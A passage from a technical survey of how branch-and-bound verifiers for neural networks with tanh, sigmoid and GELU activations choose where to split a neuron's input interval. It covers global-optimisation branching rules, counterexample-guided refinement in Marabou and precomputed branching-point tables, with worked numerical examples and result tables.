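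A small change in l can therefore greatly change how useful the zero rule is. With ReLU, splitting at zero makes the neuron exact on both sides even when zero is near the end of the interval, so a verifier built for ReLU does not need to check how far zero is from l and u, but one built for smooth functions should. A simple safeguard is to split at zero only if that leaves a reasonable share of the width on each side, and otherwise to split at the input midpoint.

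The output midpoint moves towards an endpoint in a more regular way. Far to the right, 1 − tanh(z) is close to 2e^(−2z), so 1 − tanh(u) is almost zero compared with 1 − tanh(l) when u is much larger than l. The cut then falls where the distance between tanh and 1 is about half what it is at l, which is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, above l. It therefore stays close to l, the steep end of the interval, however large u is. On 3 to 10, the output midpoint is 3.35, and it would be about the same on 3 to 100. For the sigmoid, the step is ln 2, or about 0.69.

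### The second split of the same neuron

A neuron with an S-shaped activation can be split at its inflection point, zero, only once, because zero is then an endpoint of both halves. Any further split needs another rule. The midpoint and output midpoint rules can be applied indefinitely, but they are not equally effective when repeated.

Cutting tanh on −1 to 3 at zero leaves a gap of 1.22 on the right piece, 0 to 3. Cutting that piece at its input midpoint lowers the gap to 0.32, while cutting at its output midpoint, 0.55, lowers it to 0.49. If the verifier keeps cutting the rightmost piece at its output midpoint, the next two cuts are at 0.96 and 1.34. Each takes a thin slice off the steep end and leaves a large part of the interval uncut. Cutting at the input midpoint halves the width every time, so the cubic law soon applies and each round removes about three quarters of the remaining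 gap.

For GELU, the inflection point makes a poor first cut but can be a useful second one. After a cut at zero, the half from 0 to 4 has a gap of 0.43. Cutting it at its input midpoint, 2, leaves 0.31, and cutting it at the inflection point, √2, leaves 0.28. Both gains are modest. The cut at zero has already removed most of the neuron's error, so the verifier will often do better to split a different neuron next.

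## Branching points taken from the relaxed solution: global optimisation and counterexamples

The four fixed rules use only the interval and the activation function, so they do not take into account where the proof fails. Global optimisation software had to choose both a variable and a point long before neural network verifiers did, and it takes its branching points from the solution of the relaxed problem.

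### Spatial branch and bound

Global optimisation means finding the lowest value of a function over a whole region and proving that no lower value exists. The usual method for problems with curved functions of continuous variables is spatial branch and bound. Davarnia, Kiaghadi and Qiu (2024), in *A graphical framework for global optimization of mixed-integer nonlinear programs*, still call it the prevalent framework. Tawarmalani (2004), in *Convexification and Global Optimization of Nonlinear Programs*, traces it to Falk and Soland in 1969 and McCormick in 1976.

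A solver first breaks every formula into elementary steps, with a new variable for each intermediate result. One of Tawarmalani's examples, √(exp(xy + z·ln w)·z³), needs seven new variables, including one each for xy, ln w and z·ln w. Each step is then simple enough to bound on its own.

Belotti, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Branching and Bounds Tightening Techniques for Non-Convex MINLP*, describe the loop in their open-source solver, Couenne:

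1. Take an open subproblem and narrow the variables' ranges as far as the constraints allow.
2. Replace each elementary function with straight lines and solve the resulting linear program. Its minimum is a lower bound for the subproblem, and its solution assigns a value to every variable.
3. Where another tangent would exclude this relaxed solution, add the tangent and solve again, until the bound stops improving.
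4. Optionally, run a local search for a real solution. The best real solution so far is an upper bound on the true minimum.
5. If the subproblem's lower bound is no better than that upper bound, discard the subproblem. Otherwise use the relaxed solution to choose a variable and a branching point, and split the variable's range there.

A verifier runs much the same loop with the upper bound fixed at zero, since it only has to show that h stays positive.

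Step 3 often makes a split unnecessary. Suppose the relaxed solution for y = x² is x = 1 and y = 0.5. The tangent at x = 1 gives the constraint y ≥ 2x − 1, which excludes this point. If the relaxed solution is x = 1 and y = 2 instead, with x between 0 and 3, the point lies between the curve and its chord. No straight line can exclude it without also excluding part of the curve, so the solver has to split.

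Such solvers don't work well directly on tanh networks. Davarnia and colleagues note that leading solvers, including BARON and SCIP, handle hyperbolic functions poorly or reject them. A user can rewrite the sigmoid as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which uses only standard operations, but bounding each operation separately gives much looser bounds. For z between −2 and 2, even the tightest convex bounds on the exponential and the reciprocal allow any output from 0.21 to 0.79 at z = 0, where the sigmoid is exactly 0.5. The minimum-area lines for the whole sigmoid allow only 0.47 to 0.53. Verifiers therefore bound each activation function as a whole.

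### Choosing the variable by violation

*Learning for Spatial Branching* (Ghaddar, Gómez-Casares and colleagues, 2022) sorts current solvers' rules for choosing which variable to split into two families. The first measures how badly the relaxed solution violates the nonlinear constraints, and the second predicts how much a split would raise the bound.

For a variable defined as y = f(x), Couenne measures the violation at the relaxed solution as

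|y − f(x)| / (1 + size of the gradient of f at x).

The denominator keeps the scaled violation small for steep functions on tiny intervals. If y = e^x and x lies between 20 and 20.001, the chord is up to about 60 above the curve, but splitting such a narrow interval gains almost nothing. The slope there is about 485 million, so the scaled violation is close to 10⁻⁷. For tanh the scaling hardly matters, because the slope is never more than 1 and so the denominator is never more than 2.

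Couenne scores a variable by adding 0.1 times the sum of the violations of the functions it feeds, 1.3 times the largest violation and 0.8 times the smallest. An ordinary neuron feeds only its activation function, so its score is 2.2 times that function's violation. In an LSTM, where one value can feed several functions, these coefficients affect the ranking.

Belotti and colleagues caution that this score is only loosely related to how much a split raises the bound. Like the relaxation gap, it describes the function but does not include the function's weight in the objective.

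Violation Transfer, a rule by Tawarmalani and Sahinidis, finds the shortest interval that contains the relaxed value of x and a point where f equals the relaxed value of y. For tanh on 0 to 3, suppose the relaxed solution is on the chord at 1.5, with output 0.498. Tanh reaches 0.498 at 0.55, so the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.5 and has length 0.95. The rule then multiplies this length by a weight, the sum of |π·a| over all linear constraints that contain x. Here a is the coefficient of x in the constraint, and π is the constraint's multiplier, the rate at which the bound would change if the constraint shifted.

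The weight is essential for flat curves. On 3 to 6, a relaxed solution on the chord at 4.5 gives an interval of length 1.15, longer than before, although the chord is only 0.002 below the curve. But the coefficient a includes the slope of the chord, which is 0.33 on 0 to 3 and 0.002 on 3 to 6, so multiplying by a ranks the two neurons correctly. The absolute values are also needed, because without them the terms would cancel to zero for any variable that the relaxed solution places strictly inside its range.

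No formula of this kind is best on every problem. Ghaddar and colleagues compared six rules for polynomial optimisation problems that weight the same violations differently. One rule, which weights each variable by its place in a graph of the problem, was clearly the best on a library of quadratic problems but a poor choice for many problems in a more general library. They then trained a model to choose a rule for each problem based on the problem's features, and this model outperformed every fixed rule.

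### Choosing the variable by the predicted change in the bound

Strong branching predicts the change in the bound by computing real bounds for every candidate. Reliability branching reduces the computation by doing this only near the top of the tree and then relying on records of past splits. For example, rounding down an integer variable with relaxed value 2.3 moves it by 0.3. If the bound rises by 0.6, the recorded gain is 2 per unit. When the same variable later has the value 5.4, the predicted gain from rounding down is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Couenne combines the gains from the two halves, with a weight of 0.85 on the smaller and 0.15 on the larger.

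The extension to continuous variables is awkward because, if a solver splits at the relaxed value, the variable may keep that value in the new solutions of both halves. Belotti and colleagues therefore tried several substitutes for the distance moved, including the size of the violation, the width of each half, and the distance between the old and new relaxed solutions. One variant swaps the widths, so that the narrower half gets the larger predicted gain. When the branching point is close to the upper bound u, the right half is a much tighter problem than its parent and the left half is almost unchanged.

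### The weighted-average rule for the point

Most solvers choose the branching point with a formula that has two parameters. Write x̂ for the relaxed value and m for the midpoint of the interval from l to u. The solver computes

α·x̂ + (1 − α)·m

and, if the result is within β·(u − l) of either end, moves it to that distance.

The branching rule uses the relaxed value x̂ to exclude the current relaxed solution. A chord meets its curve at both ends, so cutting at x̂ closes the gap on the chord's side at that point in both halves. The midpoint keeps the halves similar in size, and the margin β prevents a cut that leaves one trivial subproblem and one almost as hard as before.

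*On branching-point selection for trilinear monomials in spatial branch-and-bound* (Speakman and Lee, 2017) lists the default parameters of four solvers. The table applies them to a tanh neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 3 and has a relaxed value of 2.6. The last column shows how far the lower line is below tanh at 2.6.

| Rule | α | β | Branching point | Total gap | Lower-line error at 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
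| No split | | | | 2.58 | 0.170 |
| Relaxed value alone | 1 | 0 | 2.6 | 1.99 | 0 |
| SCIP | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.40 | 0.004 |
| ANTIGONE | 0.75 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.40 | 0.004 |
| BARON | 0.7 | 0.01 | 2.12 | 1.28 | 0.005 |
| Couenne | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.021 |
| Input midpoint | 0 | | 1 | 0.39 | 0.041 |

A cut at 2.6 removes all the error at the relaxed solution but leaves more than three quarters of the gap, because tanh is almost flat from 2.6 to 3. The midpoint still removes about three quarters of the error at 2.6 and leaves the smallest gap. The remaining gap matters because the relaxed solution moves after a split and may end up where the gap is still large. Couenne's parameters put the cut in the middle quarter of the interval whatever the relaxed value is, so its margin β never takes effect.

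The argument for cutting at the relaxed value also depends on how many lines the relaxation has. Couenne can bound a curve with many tangents at once, so its relaxation is exact at the ends of an interval. When a verifier uses one line on each side, its bound is exact at an end only if the line meets the curve there. In the example, the upper minimum-area line is at height 1.43 at 2.6. After a cut at 2.6, the left half's new upper line is at height 1.67 there, so the relaxation is looser than before at the point the cut was meant to tighten. Tuning the lines can fix this by moving the point of tangency to the end of the interval.

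Belotti and colleagues also describe two rules for choosing the branching point that ignore x̂. The first minimizes the total area of the two new relaxations. On a curve that bends only one way, the best point is where the curve is parallel to the chord through its endpoints, which is also where the curve and chord are furthest apart. For tanh on 0 to 3, this point is 1.15, and splitting there reduces the total area from 1.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.32 for a split at the input midpoint. The second rule searches for the point that makes the greatest distance between curve and chord equal in the two parts, to balance their difficulty.

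### The best point for a product of three variables

Speakman and Lee remark that the defaults differ considerably between solvers and that developers chose them by intuition and extensive testing. They look for a mathematical answer in one case, the product x₁x₂x₃ of three variables with non-negative ranges. They measure looseness by the four-dimensional volume of the convex hull of the product's graph, and find the split that leaves the smallest total volume. Using volume amounts to assuming that the relaxed solution is equally likely to be anywhere in the relaxation.

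Their main result is that the best variable to split is always the one with the smallest ratio of lower to upper limit. The midpoint is always the best branching point for the other two variables under their volume formula. The best point for the variable with the smallest ratio can differ from the midpoint, and they give a procedure for finding it.

Suppose x₁ ranges from 1 to 5, x₂ from 2 to 5 and x₃ from 4 to 5. The ratios of lower to upper bound are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so x₁ is the variable to split. Its best branching point is 2.96, almost the midpoint, and splitting there leaves 55 percent of the volume. Splitting x₂ at its midpoint leaves 60 percent, and splitting x₃ leaves 87 percent.

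Products of two variables are more common in neural networks, such as in LSTMs and the attention layers of transformers. Belotti and colleagues report that splitting either variable at its midpoint gives the smallest volume for such products. Both results favour settings like Couenne's over a split close to the relaxed value, but they cover one product in isolation. Volume also doesn't account for where the relaxed solution lies, which a solver can use when choosing a split.

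### Searching over points as well as variables

Strong branching on a continuous variable normally fixes the branching point first, for example with the weighted average, and then computes two bounds per variable. For problems with quadratic objectives and constraints (QCQPs), Dey, Han and Wang (2025), in *Extreme Strong Branching for QCQPs*, instead test several points for each variable and choose the best pair of variable and point.

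For each variable, the method runs one binary search over the left half of the range and another over the right. In the paper's example, the variable runs from 0 to 1. The search first bounds the part up to 0.5, which it cannot rule out, and then the part up to 0.25, whose bound is worse than the best known solution. No better solution can have the variable below 0.25, so the method permanently raises the lower limit to 0.25. The search continues at 0.375 and then at 0.3125. After searching both sides, the method fills in the missing bounds and scores each point by the product of the two improvements.

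The same trick would work in a verifier, with a positive bound as the test. Take h = 1.05 − tanh(z) with z from 0 to 3. The true minimum is 0.055, and the minimum-area lines give a bound of −0.126. A search over the right half goes as follows:

1. The part from 1.5 to 3 has a bound of 0.039, so it is proved, and u falls to 1.5.
2. The part from 0.75 up has a bound of −0.005, so it stays open.
3. The part from 1.125 up has a bound of 0.023, so it is proved, and u falls to 1.125.
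4. The remaining interval, 0 to 1.125, has a bound of 0.124, which completes the proof.

This takes four bound computations and leaves no open subproblem at any stage. Splitting at midpoints also takes four, because the left half, 0 to 1.5, has a bound of −0.033 and needs another split. The search therefore saves no computations on this neuron alone, but it could save a lot if the rest of the network left many subproblems open below each half.

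Dey and colleagues report results for problems with at most 100 variables, mainly bilinear ones such as the pooling problem, where a plant blends materials to meet quality limits. They compared the method with strong branching at a weighted-average point and with a rule designed for bilinear problems. All three rules solved the same 35 problems within an hour.

| Rule | Mean time, 35 solved problems | Mean remaining gap, 9 harder problems |
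|---|---|---|
| Strong branching at the weighted average | 148.5 s | 48.1% |
| Bilinear rule | 57.9 s | 51.2% |
| Extreme Strong Branching | 12.3 s | 8.8% |

A few slow problems account for much of the difference in the means. The geometric means are 24.1, 10.3 and 8.1 seconds, so on a typical problem the method is only slightly faster than the bilinear rule. The method solved eight of 20 structural engineering problems, while the commercial solver Gurobi solved five.

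Dey and colleagues tried a more diverse set of problems but focused on the class where the method was especially effective, so these figures come from favourable problems. The method also started from a good solution, found by running BARON for 60 seconds, which made it easier to discard parts of the range. A verifier does not need such a start because its threshold is always zero. But with 1,000 neurons and four points each, it would need 8,000 bound computations per split. Searching over points seems practical only for a shortlist like the one in filtered smart branching.

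### Why bound propagation does not supply a relaxed value

A linear program assigns a value to every variable, but bound propagation, as Shi and colleagues use it, gives only a bound and the corner of the input box where it is lowest. Running the real network at that corner doesn't reveal a violation to branch on, because every neuron then has exactly the output its activation function requires. The directional gap score avoids this problem, but only for ReLU neurons, which need no choice of branching point.

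A verifier could compute a relaxed input and output for each neuron with one extra forward pass. It would replace each activation function with the line that the backward pass used for that neuron, then run the corner through the network, and the final result would equal the bound. Xue's SigBaB does something similar, extending the solution of the relaxed problem to every layer.

In the earlier example h = 0.84 − 0.02·tanh(z₁) − tanh(z₂), the corner is at z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1. The relaxed outputs there are 1.176 and 0.855, which give the bound −0.039. The true outputs are 0.995 and 0.762, so the violations are 0.181 and 0.094. Multiplying the violations by their coefficients gives 0.004 and 0.094, so z₂ is correctly chosen as the neuron to split.

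But the relaxed value of z₂ is 1, the upper end of its interval, where no cut is possible, so the averaging is essential here. Averaging with Couenne's parameters would put the cut at 0.625, which gives bounds of 0.230 and 0.042 and completes the proof. After a few splits, the corner may also put a neuron outside its current interval, because the multipliers that represent earlier splits penalize inputs that violate those splits but don't exclude them. The verifier would then have to move the value back inside the interval before using it.

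A full linear program avoids these complications but is much slower. The method that does take its branching points from a relaxed solution uses a different kind of solver.

### Refining the relaxation around a spurious counterexample

Wu and colleagues aim to verify classifiers against realistic changes to an image, such as fog or shear. They model each change with a generative network, which produces altered images from a few input numbers, and verify the generator and the classifier as one network. The generators use ReLU in the hidden layers and sigmoids only in the output layer, with one sigmoid for each pixel value (784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10).

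Their solver is Marabou, which splits ReLU neurons exactly and, if it finds a violation, returns a value for every variable in the network. The loop around it is an instance of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique in formal verification:

1. Compute an interval for each sigmoid and replace the sigmoid with two lines. Leave the ReLU neurons exact.
2. Run Marabou on the relaxed network. If it proves the property, stop, because the property also holds for the real network.
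3. Otherwise take the violation that Marabou returns. It gives each sigmoid an input p and an output q. If q = σ(p) for every sigmoid, the counterexample is real, and the loop stops.
4. If some sigmoids have q ≠ σ(p), the counterexample is spurious. Add a tighter bound at p for these neurons and return to step 2.

The added bound consists of two straight pieces that meet on the curve at p:

σ(p) + s₁·(z − p) for z ≤ p, and σ(p) + s₂·(z − p) for z > p.

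If q is below the curve, the output must lie on or above this line, which excludes the point (p, q). If q is above the curve, the output must lie on or below the line. The slopes s₁ and s₂ must keep the whole curve on the permitted side. For a point below the curve, Wu and colleagues choose them as follows.

| Position of p | Left slope, s₁ | Right slope, s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval bends upward | tangent at p | tangent at p |
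| The whole interval bends downward | chord from l to p | chord from p to u |
| p is the inflection point | tangent at p | chord from p to u |
| p is left of an inflection point inside the interval | tangent at p | a slope no steeper than the curve anywhere from p to u |
| p is right of an inflection point inside the interval | a steep line that is below the curve by the inflection point | chord from p to u |

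The rules for a point above the curve are the mirror image. Two of the slopes, the right one in the fourth row and the left one in the fifth, are valid but not the tightest possible. For tanh on −1 to 3 with p = 1, the tightest left slope is 0.82, and the line touches the curve at about −0.46. Finding that slope takes a step-by-step search like VeriNet's, which Wu and colleagues chose to avoid.

For tanh on 0 to 3, suppose Marabou returns p = 1.5 and q = 0.498, a point on the lower line. The true output is 0.905. Because tanh bends downward on this interval, the new lower bound has two pieces, with slopes 0.60 and 0.06, the same as the two chords an ordinary split at 1.5 would produce. The upper line does not change, whereas a split would replace it too.

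The region above such a bent line isn't convex, so Marabou has to branch into the cases z ≤ 1.5 and z > 1.5. Where the activation bends upward over the whole interval, the two slopes are equal, so the bound is a single tangent that excludes the point without a split, as in step 3 of Couenne's loop.

The method uses p exactly as the solver returns it, with no averaging and no margin. This is less risky than in ordinary branching because the old lines stay in place, so a badly placed p cannot loosen the relaxation, though it can still add a pair of cases that helps little.

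### The limit on added bounds

One added bound is enough to exclude a given counterexample, but Marabou may then return another nearby. Adding a bound for every violated sigmoid excludes more counterexamples at once but makes each run slower. Wu and colleagues allow at most m new bounds in the first round and multiply the limit by k in each later round. With their choice of m = 30 and k = 2, the limits are 30, 60 and then 120.

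They tested six settings on ten problems from each of two pairs of networks. Only the chosen setting solved all 20. The setting with m = 50 and k = 1.5 solved 16 (seven of the ten MNIST problems and nine of the ten CIFAR-10 problems), and the other four solved between 17 and 19. The choice therefore matters, but the sample is too small to rank settings with such close results. They conclude that the best values vary between benchmarks.

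The limit also means that the method has to choose which neurons to refine. It goes through the sigmoids one by one and refines each violated one until it reaches the limit, without ranking them. Scoring neurons by violation weighted by influence, as in Violation Transfer, would be an obvious improvement.

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues gave every sigmoid an upper and a lower bound with two or three evenly spaced pieces from the start, instead of waiting for counterexamples. On all six pairs of MNIST networks, the largest change that the verifier could certify was smaller on average than with the refinement loop. On five of the six, it was also smaller than with plain straight-line bounds on the sigmoids and exact splits on the ReLU neurons. With 784 sigmoids, the extra cases took more time than the tighter bounds saved.

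Compared with the same plain version, the loop raised the average certified change by about 5 to 13 percent across ten pairs of networks. On the MNIST pairs, it averaged 1.5 rounds or fewer.

### Results on standard sigmoid networks

Wu and colleagues also ran the loop on ordinary robustness problems. This time the initial relaxation came from PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes small groups of neurons together and never splits sigmoids. The table shows how many of 100 MNIST digits each version verified. It also includes PRIMA's originally published counts and the upper bound implied by the counterexamples a gradient-based attack found, both as Shi and colleagues list them.

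| Sigmoid network | PRIMA, rerun by Wu and colleagues | PRIMA with refinement | PRIMA, as published | Most that attacks allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 100 | 52 | 65 | 53 | 93 |
| 6 layers of 200 | 65 | 75 | 73 | 99 |
| ConvSmall | 56 | 63 | 51 | 97 |
| 9 layers of 100 | 57 | 96 | 56 | 92 |

On the first three networks, refinement verified 13, 10 and 7 more digits and took 12 to 57 percent more time on average per verified digit. The gain on the network with layers of 200 is less certain, because PRIMA's published count is eight digits higher than the count from the rerun. Refinement verified only two more digits than the published count.

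The competition version of alpha-beta-CROWN, which could not yet split sigmoids, solved 29 of 35 sigmoid problems from the 2021 verification competition. Running the refinement loop on the rest raised the total to 30.

None of these comparisons shows whether the solver's p is a better branching point than the midpoint. They compare refinement with no refinement, and the experiment with evenly spaced pieces changed both the positions of the pieces and their number. Answering the question would require running the same loop with each point.

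The count of 96 on the nine-layer network cannot be right. The network classifies 99 of the 100 digits correctly, but Shi and colleagues used an attack to show that at most 92 are robust. Each counterexample is an actual image that the network misclassifies, so at least four of the 96 results must be false. In their comparison, no other verifier proved more than 62 digits robust on this network.

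The error must come from one of the programs or from how they were run, because the bounds added by the refinement never exclude a point on the real curve. The exact cause is unknown. SoundnessBench later exposed errors in Marabou, but there is no evidence linking them to this result. The counts for the other three networks are well below the maximum the attacks allow, so they may be correct. This doesn't confirm them, because the same program produced them.

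## Branching points optimised in advance and stored in a table

Branching at the relaxed value needs a number that bound propagation does not supply, and no fixed rule suits both tanh and GELU. In GenBaB, Shi and colleagues instead compute, before verification starts, a good branching point for every interval a neuron is likely to have, and the verifier looks the points up as it runs.

### The tightness loss

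A good point here is one that leaves a small total relaxation gap. For an activation function σ, an interval from l to u and a candidate point p, the quantity to minimize is

loss(p) = ∫ from l to p of (upper₁(z) − lower₁(z)) dz + ∫ from p to u of (upper₂(z) − lower₂(z)) dz,

where upper₁ and lower₁ are the relaxation lines for the left half, and upper₂ and lower₂ those for the right half. Shi and colleagues call this the tightness loss. All four lines change whenever p changes. As before, each integral is the width of the half times the distance between its lines at the middle.

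Shi and colleagues try every branching point p on a fine grid and keep the one with the lowest loss, though gradient descent could also find the minimum. For tanh on the interval from −1 to 3, the loss is 0.68 at p = 0.5, 0.390 at 1, 0.388 at 1.04 and 0.57 at 1.5, so the search returns 1.04.

With minimum-area lines, the search gives the following results on five intervals.

| Function | Interval | Midpoint | Gap there | Best point | Gap there |
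|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.0191 | 0.96 | 0.0188 |
| Tanh | −1 to 3 | 1 | 0.390 | 1.04 | 0.388 |
| Tanh | −1 to 5 | 2 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| GELU | −1 to 4 | 1.5 | 1.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Sine | −2 to 3 | 0.5 | 2.85 | 1.52 | 1.79 |

The sine row is an example from Shi and colleagues, who also report 1.52. The search gains almost nothing in the first two rows. It helps when the interval extends far into a flat or straight part of the curve, because the midpoint is then far from the bend.

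### Why narrow intervals barely need it

The cubic law explains the pattern. Let a and b be the widths of the left and right halves, and c₁ and c₂ the sizes of the second derivative in them. For a narrow interval that bends only one way,

total gap ≈ (c₁a³ + c₂b³)/8.

Moving p to the right by a tiny amount δ adds 3c₁a²δ/8 to the left half's gap and takes 3c₂b²δ/8 from the right half's. At the best point the two changes cancel, so

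c₁a² = c₂b².

The branching point should make cw² the same on both sides, where c is the curvature and w is the width of the side. If the curve bends four times as sharply on the left, the left side should be half as wide as the right. The gap between the bounding lines at the middle of each side is about cw²/8, so this condition also makes the gaps about equal.

(Moving p also shifts the middle of each half. Allowing for this, the right place to measure the curvature is two thirds of the way from the outer end of the half to p.)

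For tanh on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the curvatures at those places are 0.74 and 0.55, and the best widths are 0.46 and 0.54. The products of curvature and squared width are 0.157 and 0.160, which agree well even though the interval is not very narrow.

As an interval shrinks, the activation function's curvature becomes more similar in the two halves, and the distance from the midpoint to the best branching point falls with the square of the width. For tanh around z = 1, that distance is about 0.04 for an interval of width 1 and 0.01 for width 0.5. An optimised point is therefore most useful the first one or two times a verifier splits a neuron, and after that the midpoint works just as well.

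### The table and its cost

The table covers limits from −5 to 5. For functions of one input, Shi and colleagues use steps of 0.01, which gives 1,001 possible values for each limit and about a million pairs. At four bytes per stored point, the table takes 4 MB, the size they report. For functions of two inputs, such as a product, an entry depends on four limits. They use steps of 0.1 for these, which gives about 104 million combinations, and the table takes 800 MB.

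The times below are for a single 2017-era graphics card, an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti.

| Model | Time to build the table |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 49 s |
| Tanh | 55 s |
| GELU | 82 s |
| Sine | 112 s |
| Vision transformer | 746 s |
| LSTM | 761 s |

The last two include products. The transformer's table takes about twelve minutes to build, two and a half times the limit Shi and colleagues allow for one verification problem, but they build the table once per model and use it for every problem on that model. Spread over 100 problems, that is about 7.5 seconds each. The loss for a single function doesn't depend on the network's weights, so one sigmoid table could serve every sigmoid network.

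To split a neuron, the verifier uses the table entry whose limits are closest to the neuron's. If that entry gives no valid point, it uses the midpoint. Rounding the limits does little harm because the loss is flat near its minimum. An interval narrower than the grid step contains no grid point, but the midpoint is the right choice there.

Intervals that extend beyond 5 matter more. For tanh on −1 to 12, the closest entry is the one for −1 to 5, which gives a cut at 1.23 and leaves a gap of 1.18. The best point is about 1.53, with a gap of 1.03, while the midpoint, 5.5, leaves a gap of 5.58. An entry for the wrong interval can therefore still be far better than the midpoint. If both limits are above 5, the closest entry is 5 to 5, which has no point inside it to cut at, so the verifier uses the midpoint. This hardly matters for tanh and GELU, since both are nearly straight above 5. It could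 matter for the sine, which bends everywhere, but subtracting 2π would often bring the interval back into the table. For example, 6 to 9 becomes −0.28 to 2.72.

Functions with more inputs would need far larger tables. Shi and colleagues suggest a coarser grid, or a small neural network that predicts the point. A bad prediction could slow the proof but never invalidate it, as long as the program moves any point outside the interval back inside.

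### From a smaller gap to a better output bound

The rule assumes that a smaller gap means tighter lines, and that tighter lines mean a better bound on h. Shi and colleagues are right to claim only that tighter relaxations "can often lead to tighter verified bounds".

*PREMAP* (2024) sketches a proof of the second step for ReLU networks. If the split neuron's new lines lie between the old ones at every point, the improvement carries through each backward step, and the final linear bound is at least as high as before for every input. This condition is much stronger than requiring a smaller area, and minimum-area lines on a smooth curve don't meet it. For tanh on 0 to 3, a split loosens the upper line around 1.5, where the old one touched the curve, but the total area still falls because the lines tighten more elsewhere.

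This often does no harm. In the earlier example h = 1.05 − tanh(z), with z from 0 to 3, splitting at the midpoint left one half unproved. Splitting at the smallest-area point, 1.13, gives positive lower bounds of 0.121 and 0.023, which completes the proof.

For GELU on −1 to 4 with coefficient +1, splitting at the smallest-area point, 0.21, gives a bound of −0.26 on the worse half, slightly below the −0.22 from splitting at zero. Zero is almost exactly the best point for this bound, although it leaves a larger gap.

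The loss does not account for the neuron's input value at the worst-case input to the network. In the GELU example, that value is at the left end of the interval, where the lower line's error is largest, and a shorter left half helps there. The table depends only on l and u, so it gives the same branching point whichever end matters. One possible remedy is to branch at a weighted average of the neuron's worst-case value and the table's point, as global solvers do with the midpoint.

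The loss also omits the neuron's coefficient. For a single function, the coefficient's size doesn't affect the best branching point, because it multiplies the gaps of both halves equally. Its sign can affect the point, because it determines whether the bound uses the lower or upper lines, but the shift is small for tanh on 0 to 3. Counting only the lower lines' error moves the best point from 1.13 to 1.15, and counting only the upper lines' error moves it to 1.09. The coefficient's size does matter when choosing which neuron to split, and BBPS already accounts for it there.

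Zhang and colleagues, whose two-sigmoid example showed that looser lines can prove a property when minimum-area lines cannot, also found that choosing lines neuron by neuron is provably best for the whole network when every weight is non-negative. Each output of such a network rises with every input, so its minimum is at the corner where all inputs are lowest, and each neuron is then at the bottom of its interval, l. Any lower line that is exact at l gives the exact minimum, even a horizontal one that encloses a very large area, so area is not a useful guide in this case.

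### Whether such a split can loosen the relaxation

Lin and Hong use the same loss to place the cuts in their LSTM experiments, and they state that the rule "never loosens the abstraction". They argue that p = l and p = u both amount to no split, so the minimum over all p cannot be larger than the original gap.

This is true of the area for any branching point. The parent's lines remain valid on both sides of the split, so the minimum-area lines there can't enclose more in total than the parent's did. The guarantee is therefore no reason to prefer the optimised point over zero or the midpoint.

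The area of the relaxation also doesn't measure how tight the output bound is, and a split that reduces the area can make the bound worse. For −tanh(z) with z from −1 to 12, the upper line on tanh without a split is the tangent at 5.5, which is almost horizontal, and the output's lower bound is −1.0004. Splitting at the smallest-area point, 1.53, reduces the area from 11.45 to 1.03. But the new upper line on the left part rises steeply from the curve at −1 and reaches 1.30 at the cut, so the lower bound there drops to −1.30, while the true minimum is −0.91.

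Keeping the parent's bound restores the guarantee. Lin and Hong recompute the intervals of later time steps, so a looser line could widen those too. The verifier would then have to keep the tighter of the old and new limits.

### Lines that the verifier tunes afterwards

In that example, the tangent at 1.53 is a much better upper line for the left half. It is valid and gives the exact bound. A verifier that tunes its lines would find it.

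Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, describe a way to make any bounding line tunable. For a chosen slope m, the line is raised just until no part of the curve lies above it. Its intercept is then the maximum of σ(z) − m·z on the interval. For tanh, this maximum occurs at l, at u, or at a point where the curve's slope is m, so a few evaluations are enough. With m = 0.1 on 0 to 3, it occurs at 1.82, and the line is 0.1z + 0.767. For functions without such a formula, the program encloses the curve between two chains of straight segments and applies the same method to them. Every slope gives a valid line, so gradient descent can choose the slope that gives the best output bound.

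The tightness loss is computed for each p from one pair of slopes per half, but the verifier may use very different slopes. In the GELU example with coefficient +1, the horizontal line at −0.17 is a valid lower line for the whole interval from −1 to 4 and gives the exact minimum. Tuning the slopes finds this line, so the neuron needs no split and the choice between 0.21 and zero no longer matters.

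A verifier that tunes its bounds cannot improve a chord, so a loss suited to it would mostly measure the error on the chord side. For tanh on 0 to 3, this moves the branching point only from 1.13 to 1.15, so the existing table would probably still be good enough for curves that bend one way.

### Products and values that feed several functions

For a product xy, as in LSTMs and transformers, the relaxation is a pair of planes over a rectangle, and the loss becomes a double integral. If x has a range of width X and y a range of width Y, the planes that minimize the integral leave

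gap = X²Y²/2.

A cut that divides X into widths a and b leaves a gap of (a² + b²)·Y²/2, which is smallest when a = b. The best point is therefore always the midpoint, as it was when global optimisers measured volume, and a split there removes half of the gap. By this measure, an 800 MB table for a product on its own is unnecessary, because (l + u)/2 gives the best point.

Area is also a weak guide for choosing the planes themselves. Two different lower planes, and every mixture of them, tie for the smallest integral. Shi and colleagues let the verifier tune the mixture, which can change the output bound a great deal without changing the loss.

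The table is more useful when one value feeds several functions. In an LSTM, the cell state, which carries the network's memory from step to step, enters both a tanh and a product with a gate. Splitting the cell state tightens both, so Shi and colleagues minimize the sum of the two losses. If the cell state ranges from −1 to 5 and the gate from 0 to 1, the best splitting point is 1.23 for the tanh, 2 for the product, and about 1.6 for the sum.

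Here the best branching point depends on the size of the coefficients. If the tanh's output had ten times the product's influence on h, the weighted sum would be smallest near 1.3, but the unweighted loss would still give 1.6. A verifier could correct this only by computing the point during the search, when it knows the coefficients.

### Splits into more than two pieces

The 2023 version of the method cut intervals into K equal pieces, without using a table. Each outer piece needs one multiplier to enforce its boundary, as in an ordinary split. A middle piece from p₁ to p₂ needs two, because the verifier must enforce both z ≥ p₁ and z ≤ p₂.

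A three-way split takes three bound computations. Reaching the same three pieces with two successive two-way splits takes four, because the verifier also bounds the piece that it then splits again. The extra computation lets it choose the second cut after seeing the result of the first.

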